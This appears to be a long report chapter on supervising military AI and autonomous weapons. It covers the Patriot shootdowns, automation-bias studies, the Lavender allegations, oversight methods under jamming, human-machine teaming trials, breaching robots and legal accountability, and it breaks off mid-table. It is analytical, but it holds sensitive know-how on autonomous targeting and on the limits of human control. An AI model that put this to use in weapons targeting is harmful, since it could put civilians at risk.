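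After the shootdowns, the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had trusted the machine naively and had failed to prepare crews to supervise it. Watching an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one, but the Army had treated it as an easier version of the same job. A crew that seldom has to intervene gets little practice at recognising when it should, so training has to provide it. At the river, an operator might need to see dozens of planted mistakes in exercises for every real one.

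Better training would not have fixed everything. Even an expert crew has trouble using a mode that offers hardly any way to intervene, and the officer's order on 2 April would have been harmless if switching to "ready" had not also caused the system to fire.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The Patriot crews acted on bad information. An operator at the river would make the second mistake if they stopped watching a drone because it had raised no alarm.

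In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how people respond to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and the survey described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

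People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The figure was 25 per cent among those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that conclusion, but how often people change their answers is a poor measure of automation bias, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. People's backgrounds also predicted their individual decisions only weakly.

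A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates good advice from bad. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The study looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
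| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all AI trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all AI trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had been thoroughly tested as when it had not, whereas testing made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain these results, but the cadets were also much better at the task in practice rounds (77 per cent right, against 52), and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but could not separate the effect of training from the effect of whom West Point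 admits. The survey also did not test how people respond when they are tired or responsible for a real aircraft.

As the last row shows, both groups also passed up a great deal of good advice, though some participants may have felt sure of their first answer. Rejecting good advice in combat can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Telling operators to distrust their machines would therefore prevent some mistakes but cause others.

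### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious public allegation of hasty supervision concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender. The officers said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that its users knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man.

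The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it complied with international law and Israeli rules.

Kahn and colleagues call the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect" in a footnote citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot settle this without records of how long officers spent on the checks and what they looked at.

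The worry would remain even if the footnote's version were correct. A commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 people accepts about 3,700 mistakes, and a quick check that the target is a man would catch very few of them. If the officers' account is right, a human was in the loop for every strike but did almost nothing to prevent these mistakes.

Longer checks would have been possible. At 20 minutes per name, 30 analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about seven weeks. That is slow for an army at war, but few of those names can have required a decision within seconds, as an incoming missile does.

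### Oversight without approving every action

A human who cannot usefully approve each action can keep machines under control in other ways. These methods differ mainly in when they take time and in what happens under jamming.

| Method | At the crossing | Delay to an attack | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | The operator confirms every target | As long as the operator takes | No attack |
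| Limits set beforehand | The leader fixes the area, times and permitted targets | None, though planning takes time | The limits still apply |
| Alerts on exceptions | The drone asks about anything doubtful | None in clear cases, a wait in doubtful ones | Nobody answers, so the drone must treat doubt as a no |
| Abort command | The operator can stop a drone on its way to a target | None, unless the drone pauses to allow it | Nobody can abort |

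Limits set beforehand, a form of prior control, are the only method in the table that neither slows the attack nor needs a radio. Their drawback is missed opportunities, such as the unmarked mortar that the drone must leave alone.

Alerts save time only if they are fairly rare. Suppose an operator's four drones each classify two objects a minute, or 480 an hour in total, and each alert takes 30 seconds to resolve. If the software flags 5 per cent of the objects as uncertain, the operator gets 24 alerts an hour and spends 12 minutes on them. In fog it may flag 20 per cent, and the 96 alerts would take 48 minutes. The unit could raise the threshold for an alert, but the operator would then miss more mistakes. Mistakes that the software makes with high confidence trigger no alert, so the operator should sometimes check objects that were not flagged.

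An abort command is useful only if the operator has time to give it. A drone that starts its attack from 600 metres away at 20 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds. If the operator takes ten seconds to notice and ten to decide, ten seconds remain. If both armed drones attack at once and the operator judges them in turn, the second decision comes at the moment of impact. A drone could circle for another 15 seconds before its final dive to give the operator more time, but meanwhile the mortar might fire again or a vehicle might reach the bank.

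### When the link is lost

Planners should expect to lose contact with machines, because it happens even when there is no enemy. The robots at Fort Campbell lost contact whenever buildings blocked their line of sight to the base station.

The most important choice for an armed drone is what it does when it receives no signal from its operator. If it attacks until somebody tells it to stop, nobody can stop it once the enemy jams the link. If it attacks only while it keeps receiving permission, the same jamming prevents it from attacking. An army can't avoid both risks, but it can choose between them for each task. The second is usually better, since a drone that fails to attack can often try again, though people may die in the meantime.

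A compromise is to let permission to attack expire, for example three minutes after an operator marks a mortar. Jamming during those three minutes would not stop the attack, but once they had passed, the drone would have to break off.

Other machines need different rules. At the crossing they might be:

- Scouting drones continue their search and keep enough battery to get back.
- Ground robots with machine guns stop firing and stay where they are.
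- Supply robots stop unless a soldier beside them tells them to move.
- Drones returning home follow a route that avoids friendly troops and does not lead the enemy to the platoon.
- When contact returns, any machine near a target reports first, and the rest wait their turn.

Designers have to build these options into a system before a soldier can choose them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and recommends certification before the military awards a contract. The Patriot shootdowns support much of this argument, because crews could not add the decision points that designers had left out. But training and procedures also contributed to the shootdowns, and an army can improve or weaken those at any time.

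### How many machines are too many?

"Too many" needs a testable definition. A reasonable one is the number of machines at which an operator fails to stop bad attacks in time more often than the army will accept.

To find how many machines one person can oversee, researchers could have the same soldiers supervise three, six, nine and twelve unarmed drones in different orders. The soldiers should not have helped build the system. The researchers would plant mistakes, some after a long dull period and some in several drones at once, and would jam the link without warning. They would count the bad attacks that the soldiers missed, the good attacks that the soldiers stopped by mistake, and the seconds that supervision added. They could also measure workload, but a soldier may be relaxed because he or she failed to notice a problem.

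Testers should also run the same machines without an operator. If twelve machines make as many bad attacks with an operator as without one, the operator is not overseeing them, even if doctrine says otherwise. The number of machines one person can oversee would almost certainly vary with the job. One person might supervise a dozen scouting drones well, but only one drone that is about to attack.

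## Do mixed teams do better than soldiers or machines alone?

A platoon that understands its machines and supervises them well could still take the river crossing no faster, and with no fewer losses, than a platoon without machines. To find out whether the machines help, an army must first decide what to compare the mixed platoon with.

### Three comparisons

A mixed team can do better than soldiers without a machine, better than the machine alone, or better than whichever of those two is best. Claims that teaming works often don't specify which of these they mean. Suppose an army hides 100 mortars at each of three sites and counts how many each arrangement finds:

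| Site | Soldiers alone | Software alone | Soldiers with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open riverbank | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| Woods | 70 | 50 | 78 |
| Village | 65 | 40 | 60 |

The mixed team beats both soldiers alone and software alone only in the woods, a result that researchers call synergy. On the riverbank, the team finds 15 more mortars than soldiers alone but five fewer than software alone. The army could still truthfully report that software helped its soldiers. In the village, the manufacturer could report that adding soldiers raised its software's score by 20, but soldiers alone do better than the team. Mixed teams at every site would find 213 of the 300 mortars. The army would find 223 if it used software alone on the riverbank, a mixed team in the woods and soldiers alone in the village.

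A real test would also have to count false alarms, because software that flagged every drainpipe would find all the mortars.

If law or policy requires a human to approve attacks, an army can't use the machine alone, so the most useful comparison is between mixed teams and unaided soldiers. But an army that keeps a human in the loop because it expects better decisions needs to know how well the machine does alone.

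### What the experiments found

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with civilians. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper combined different kinds of score using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores.

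People with AI outscored people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone.

Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. Combinations also fell short when people had to choose between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but this estimate rests on only 34 results and the gain could be due to chance. Deciding whether an object is a mortar or a cart is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a plan is closer to creation. The planning program at battalion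 headquarters may therefore be a better candidate for teaming than the drone's classifier.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

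Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A rough calculation fits this explanation. If people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12 per cent of the reviews and 5 per cent of the birds. Someone who always knew which to believe would then score 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. People came close to that limit with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers.

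In more than 95 per cent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the job from the start. Those combinations did slightly better than people or the AI alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a similar analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* in October, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The margins of error in the two analyses overlap, so this does not show that teams have got worse.

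Better models may not close the gap, because as the AI improves, people have fewer of its mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule it when it is right. Scharre conceded in the debate over centaurs and minotaurs that this happened in chess. Dividing the job between people and the AI looks more promising. Teams that did this in the 2026 analysis did better, although those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

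The newer figures call for some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### When a machine replaces a teammate

An army short of soldiers may also have to choose whether to fill a place in a team with a machine or another person. O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* summarises a review of 76 experiments in which machines had roles of their own, and reports that mixed teams tended to do worse than all-human ones.

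Communication seems to be one reason. Eighteen of the experiments used a simulated drone with a pilot, a navigator and a photographer, who had to share information to get usable pictures. All-human teams gave more status updates and had to repeat fewer requests, because people more often passed on information before anyone asked for it. The review's searches ended in 2020, before large language models were in wide use, so this gap may be smaller today.

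More encouragingly for armies, training people and machines together consistently helped, and greater autonomy generally led to better results. But in 11 of the 15 studies that varied autonomy, the more autonomous machine took on more of the tasks, so the benefit may have come from giving people less to do. O'Neill also reports that machines were no more useful on difficult tasks, where a platoon would most want help.

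### How far the laboratory resembles combat

Most of those 76 experiments simulated military or emergency work, but all took place in laboratories, mostly with student teams formed for the experiment and with little at stake. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They see settings becoming more realistic since 2020, but games are still among the most common, and they call for studies that follow teams over time in real work.

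Combat differs from these tasks in ways that could change the results. Unlike birds, enemies will disguise themselves once software has learned to recognise them. Accuracy scores also count every mistake equally, whether it is a missed mortar or an attack on a family.

The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that people or machines cannot do alone, which include much of what armies want from teaming. Scouting a river crossing, for example, can require both a drone to view the far bank and a soldier who understands why the crossing matters. The experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence about an operator who checks a classifier's answers, but very little about a robot truck that clears mines.

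### Breaching obstacles with robots

In a breach, engineers open a lane through mines, wire and other obstacles, usually under fire. The US Army assumes it could lose half the force assigned to a deliberate breach, according to Army Times' *The US Army goes into the breach — without soldiers*. That risk makes breaching an obvious job for machines, even if they do it clumsily.

The Army has been working on autonomous breaching in Project Sandhills since late 2022 (Biesecker, *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*). In August 2026, the 20th Engineer Brigade spent two weeks on Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) describes soldiers building routes on a computer and sending autonomous trucks to clear obstacles.

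The trucks were Ford pickups with self-driving equipment. According to Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026), one placed an explosive line charge, and another carried a shotgun turret that destroyed two flying targets. Small drones took off from a container, while a crew used software to look for mines in aerial images. The turret tracked drones by sound and sight, but a human had to authorise it to fire. Roaten explains in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles* that engineers had added the turret because small attack drones, now common in Ukraine, could destroy the trucks before they reached the obstacle.

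Allums, writing for the Army, reports that the trucks cleared the obstacles and that the systems could reduce risk and speed up an attack. He gives no success rate, times or number of mines left in the lane, and mentions no crewed breach of the same obstacles for comparison. Neither Allums nor Axios describes an enemy jamming the trucks or shooting at them, and the companies that supplied the equipment had staff on the range. Sandhills gave soldiers and manufacturers a chance to try equipment and improve it, which is a sensible use of two weeks but can't show that robots breach better than engineers.

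An exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026 came closer to real combat, because soldiers had to break through defences held by a simulated enemy. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) describes how a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division first sent drones to simulate an attack on the enemy's jammers. More drones then flew in waves of five, some to attack bunkers and vehicles and others to drop smoke. Finally, two ground robots carried explosive charges forward to blow a gap in the wire while the infantry waited.

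The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, called the breach a success but acknowledged problems. Each drone needed its own operator. When soldiers elsewhere in the exercise tried to fly three at once, it "didn't work that well", though a company of the brigade has since managed three to five with fewer problems. Bell also wants sturdier ground robots that don't get stuck on rough terrain. The brigade would need about 1,000 drones a week. At $750 each, without night vision or terminal guidance, they would cost $750,000. Bell accepts that the drones must compete with artillery on cost.

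DARPA tested a clearer division of labour at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, with four self-driving vehicles searching for targets and one operator deciding whether to strike (Campbell and Slayton, 2026, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*). The first vehicle climbed a hill and stopped when it detected a possible target, and two others moved up to support it. The attack was simulated, and this demonstration had no comparison group either.

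### Dogfights and drone wingmen

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began with simulated dogfights in August 2020, in which a program built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The program had an advantage in the simulator because it always had exact information about the other aircraft's position. It also made head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The contest did not test how a pilot and the program would perform as a team.

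The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with safety pilots on board. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, but officials did not publish who won. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that software flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet.

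AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within sight of the other aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The next step is combat at longer range, where pilots depend more on sensors and missiles than on tight turns. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI agents using an infrared sensor made 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop.

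These flights are strong evidence that software can fly a fighter. They are much weaker evidence about teaming, since a count of intercepts doesn't show how many a pilot would have made alone, or whether a pilot working with the software would have done better than either alone.

Drone wingmen are an obvious way to test whether mixed teams do better. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the Air Force's first collaborative combat aircraft are taking part in their largest evaluations so far. No one seems to have published a comparison of the same pilots flying the same mission with and without wingmen yet. The Air Force should make that comparison, compare the drones with the extra crewed fighters the same money could buy, and account for how much attention pilots give their drones.

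### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested machines against an enemy trying to destroy them. Ukrainian ground robots have mostly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded. According to Breaking Defense, reports of robot assaults were becoming more common by June 2026, and in unusual cases drones and ground robots had taken Russian positions with no infantry nearby. Their operators were reportedly miles away.

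Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade claimed in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Such claims show what is possible but not how often such attempts succeed, because units have good reasons to publicise successes and seldom report how many attempts failed.

With terminal guidance, the operator of a small attack drone marks the target, and the drone's computer flies the rest of the way even if the link drops. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones used for each success falls from nearly seven to about 1.3.

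These are broad estimates, not the results of a trial in which both kinds of drone attacked the same targets. Units may save the more expensive drones for targets they expect to hit. But even a much smaller gain could matter, because a success rate of 45 per cent would reduce the number of drones used per success to just over two.

The figures compare operators with and without automated help. They suggest that teaming works well when each side has a separate job, as it seemed to in the experiments. They do not show how well a drone would do if it also chose the target, or how often operators mark the wrong thing.

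### Fewer soldiers at risk

The goal of most breaching trials is to keep soldiers out of danger. Machines can do this without improving anyone's decisions, and they may not even need to be as reliable as the soldiers they replace.

Suppose 30 engineers always open a lane but lose 15 people each time. Now suppose robots go first and succeed two times in three, and the engineers go in only when the robots fail. If the engineers still lose 15 people each time they go in, the average loss falls to five per lane. A failed attempt may also alert the enemy, but even if the engineers then lose 20, the average is just under seven.

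The robots might also be slow. If the battalion waiting behind them loses ten more soldiers to artillery during the delay, the average loss rises to about 17, which is worse than before. An army that counted only losses among engineers would report a success, so it should count losses across the whole force, including the operators and mechanics, whom the enemy will also try to kill.

By contrast, a classifier that correctly identifies the family with a cart improves a decision without taking any soldier out of danger. Figures on soldiers' losses would not measure this benefit, or the harm if the classifier made civilians less safe.

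### A trial with a control group

An army could answer much of the question by having four kinds of platoon attempt the same river crossing:

- Soldiers with their present equipment.
- Soldiers with robots and drones.
- Robots and drones that follow a play written beforehand, with nobody supervising them.
- Soldiers with their present equipment, plus the extra people and weapons that the money for the machines would buy.

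Without the last group, which is easy to forget, the army could not tell whether the machines had helped or whether any platoon with a larger budget would have done as well.

The organisers should assign platoons to the groups at random and give them all the same amount of time to train. The weapons would fire no live ammunition, and actors would play civilians. An opposing force could jam signals, set up decoys and change its tactics as it learned, and would be rewarded for winning. Every attempt should count, including those in which a robot got stuck before reaching the river, because leaving out failures would make the machines look more reliable than they are.

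The army should report success, time, losses and attacks on civilians separately. A single score would hide the trade-offs, and commanders may reasonably disagree about how much longer a mission should take to save a soldier's life. The army should also report results for each task, since the machines may be excellent at scouting but poor at telling a mortar team from civilians.

A convincing trial would be large. If ordinary platoons succeeded 60 per cent of the time and the army wanted a good chance of detecting an improvement to 80 per cent, it would need about 80 attempts by each of the four kinds of platoon, or 320 in all. Full-scale exercises are too expensive to repeat that often. Platoons could make most of the attempts on short courses over several months, and a few larger exercises could test whether the results also applied at that scale. Attacks on civilians would probably be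 rarer, so measuring a change in them would take many more attempts.

The Army could start with a smaller test. It has chosen four firms to build robotic breaching prototypes and plans an assessment in early 2027, according to *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026). If engineers breached some of the same obstacles in the usual way, against the same opposing force, the assessment would have the control group that Sandhills lacked.

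## Who answers for what the team does?

Even a platoon that does better with machines than without them will sometimes kill the wrong people. Suppose that at 04:40 an operator at the river correctly marks a mortar and sends the armed drone to attack it. Ten seconds later, jamming cuts the link. While the drone is on its way, a farmer's van stops in front of the mortar and blocks the camera's view. The drone's tracking software transfers the mark from the mortar to the van, and the drone hits the van, killing three people.

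Under international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, states must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects, as the ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026) explains.

### A superior's duty

A commander can be criminally responsible in two ways, according to the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*. One is by ordering an unlawful attack. The other, called command responsibility, is by failing to act when subordinates commit crimes. It requires that the commander:

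- had effective control over the subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes;
- knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to commit them;
- did not take the necessary and reasonable steps in his or her power to prevent or punish the crimes.

Treaties differ on what the commander must have known. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, also covers military commanders who "should have known" in the circumstances. It is more lenient towards civilian superiors, such as a company's managers, covering them only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed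 to it.

A commander who avoids finding out about a crime can therefore be guilty, but merely being in charge when it happened is not enough. Punishing the culprits later does not excuse a commander who could have stopped the crime, according to a ruling in the Case Matrix Network's collection.

### Why a drone is not a subordinate

*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) explains why a drone cannot be treated as its commander's subordinate. Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. A crime requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, and a drone has no guilty mind. The commander must also be able to punish the subordinate or refer the case to prosecutors, and reprogramming a drone is not punishment.

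Some lawyers reply that commanders control autonomous weapons much as they control troops, since they can withdraw them, replace them or confine them to an area. Spadaro answers that commanders can do this with any weapon, such as a howitzer, without making it a subordinate. Others compare the machine to a soldier with a legal excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, whose commander may still be guilty of failing to prevent the act. Spadaro thinks this comparison fails because such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can ever form a criminal intention.

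The knowledge requirement is also hard to apply because commanders often lack technical expertise, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out.

The drone's operator is a subordinate, so a commander can still be responsible for a crime the operator commits with the drone. But if the drone acted so independently that the operator committed no crime, the commander has no crime to answer for either.

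The law of war treats the drone as a weapon, so it is more useful to ask how people chose and used it. A commander who deliberately sends a drone to kill civilians is as guilty as one who shells them. People who plan or decide on an attack must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including when they choose a weapon. Spadaro argues that this implies a duty to understand the weapon. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under international law, but the state may be responsible for the failure.

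### The responsibility gap

We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict it. In *The responsibility gap*, the paper that named the problem, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can predict what a machine that learns will do, so neither the maker nor the operator can fairly be held responsible for it. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

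Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur article, applied a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considered who might answer for it:

- The designers built the machine to make its own choices, and may have warned the buyer that it would sometimes choose badly.
- The commanding officer sent it, but the more it decides for itself, the less the officer's orders determine what it does.
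- The machine made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish it.

Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical. According to a passage quoted in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, these weapons are unfair either to the potential casualties or to the officer who takes the blame.

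The aircraft in Sparrow's example had reasons for what it did, while the drone at the river lost track of its target. A faulty tracker is much more like a faulty fuse, which armies have long experience investigating. Sparrow's argument applies better to a machine that decides for itself what "keep the crossing safe" permits.

"Responsible" also has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain their part in what happened, no official who answers to the public, or nobody who takes on the duty to prevent harm. Even if nobody deserves prison for the deaths in the van, the army could still owe the family an explanation.

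### Can the people involved cover the gap?

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) thinks that in almost all cases one or more humans will obviously be responsible for deciding to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows.

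In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) extends this to weapons that nobody can reach after launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when farmers are at home. Users who take no such precautions still have control, but they use it negligently. He compares them to someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter doesn't control where each bullet lands, but is plainly responsible for firing.

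Wood assumes that the weapon does not learn during use, so he leaves out a case that is particularly difficult for Matthias's critics. An army can narrow the responsibility gap by freezing a weapon's software before a mission.

Wood's argument works well for limitations that users know about, but less well for hidden faults, because a person can be responsible for launching a weapon without being to blame for everything it does. Similarly, we don't blame a careful driver for a brake defect that the manufacturer concealed.

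IEET's article suggests that existing legal doctrines can fill the gap in responsibility, since courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. But nobody at the river wanted civilians to die, so a doctrine designed for people with bad intentions is of limited help.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the gap matters only if it is larger than the one soldiers already leave. If a corporal had honestly mistaken the van for a military vehicle and fired, that might not have been a crime either. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people, and denies that mistakes in war must always leave such a gap. Heller's comparison is fair for a single mistake, but a corporal can explain what went wrong. A software fault may be in every drone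 of the same type, so failing to trace it is much more dangerous.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that investigators will find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here, blaming the nearest person protects the system's reputation.

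Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, and the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and two days earlier someone had left other valves closed after a test, which no indicator in the control room showed. A presidential commission described these wider problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and the press blamed human error in headlines. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish objects that much of the blame went no further than them.

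Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. This is a less clear example of a crumple zone because investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and so may have deserved some of the blame, though not necessarily all of it.

The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot officer may have made the same mistake. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that designers can create a crumple zone by giving someone a decision without enough time or information to make it. At the river, the operator is the most likely to be blamed, because the operator's command will be the last human one in the log.

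### What each person knew

Suppose investigators learn the following about the van:

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In 3 of 40 trials in which a vehicle passed in front of the target, the new software switched to the vehicle. The release notes mentioned this. | Made the drone break off whenever something blocked its view |
| Tester | All 200 test attacks hit, but none took place near traffic. The report called the drone "reliable against stationary targets". | Tested it near traffic, or approved it only for places without any |
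| Battalion commander | The test report was good, and a patrol had seen farmers using the track before dawn. | Asked what the tests had left out, and told the platoon about the farmers |
| Platoon leader | The map showed a track inside the box, but nobody had mentioned traffic. | Asked about the track, or excluded it from the box |
| Operator | In training, the drone had once switched from a crate to a passing truck. A technician restarted it and wrote nothing down. | Told the platoon leader; nothing after the link dropped |

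The developer and the operator knew something about the fault, and the commander knew about the farmers, but nobody knew about both. Philosophers call this kind of case a problem of many hands, because many people contribute to a harm and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The cause here is mostly poor communication, which an army can fix.

The tester's wording was much of the problem. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task with a particular user. If the tester had written "not tested near traffic", the commander would probably have thought of the farmers.

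The operator is the least to blame of the five, having marked a real mortar and reported the fault to a technician, and could do nothing once the link dropped. The commander seems more to blame than the platoon leader, because the commander had the patrol's report and the leader did not. The developer knew most about the fault and disclosed it, but knew nothing about this road and could not choose where the army would fly.

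### Blame under the four views

On the tool view, whoever chose and used the drone is to blame, unless the drone was defective. The leader's play allowed an attack only while the mortar stayed in sight, so the drone failed to carry out a lawful order. Investigators would therefore look closely at the developer and the tester, as they would if a shell with a bad fuse had fallen short.

People who think of the drone as a teammate may assign it some of the blame, as Shneiderman feared. The engineers' version of the teammate view is more useful because it focuses on who depended on whom. The drone depended on the operator to notice that it had the wrong target, but the designers let it attack when the operator could not see what its sensors detected.

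The handler view gives the clearest answer by making the handler responsible. *Principles into Practice* cites the ethicist Deane Baker's analogy of a dog owner, who is accountable even if the dog attacks someone unexpectedly. Wood likewise argues that allowing for a dog's mistakes is a core part of the handler's job, since the handler decides when to take off the muzzle. This is easier to accept when accountability means paying compensation than when it means prison. It is also fair only if handlers have the long training and the right to refuse that Wood wants for them. The operator at the river had neither, so calling that person a handler after the accident would only create another crumple zone.

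If the planning program had chosen the target and the platoon leader had orders to follow the program, blame would move up to the commander who gave those orders, because putting the program in charge would be the most important decision. The leader would still have to refuse an obviously unlawful plan, but this one would have looked lawful.

### Ninety seconds to authorise a strike

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has more control than the platoon leader but very little time. At 02:47 a partner country's AI recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard a commander must meet in this situation. Until it does, units should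 write their own procedures, and the article sketches five:

| Procedure | What people do | What it leaves for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and a flag for the source of its data. The commander acknowledges each. | What the commander heard before deciding |
| Bias flag | Someone tags the target if the data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has recently changed. | Known reasons for doubt |
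| Second pair of eyes | A second authority must approve strikes above a set level of risk. | Who else agreed |
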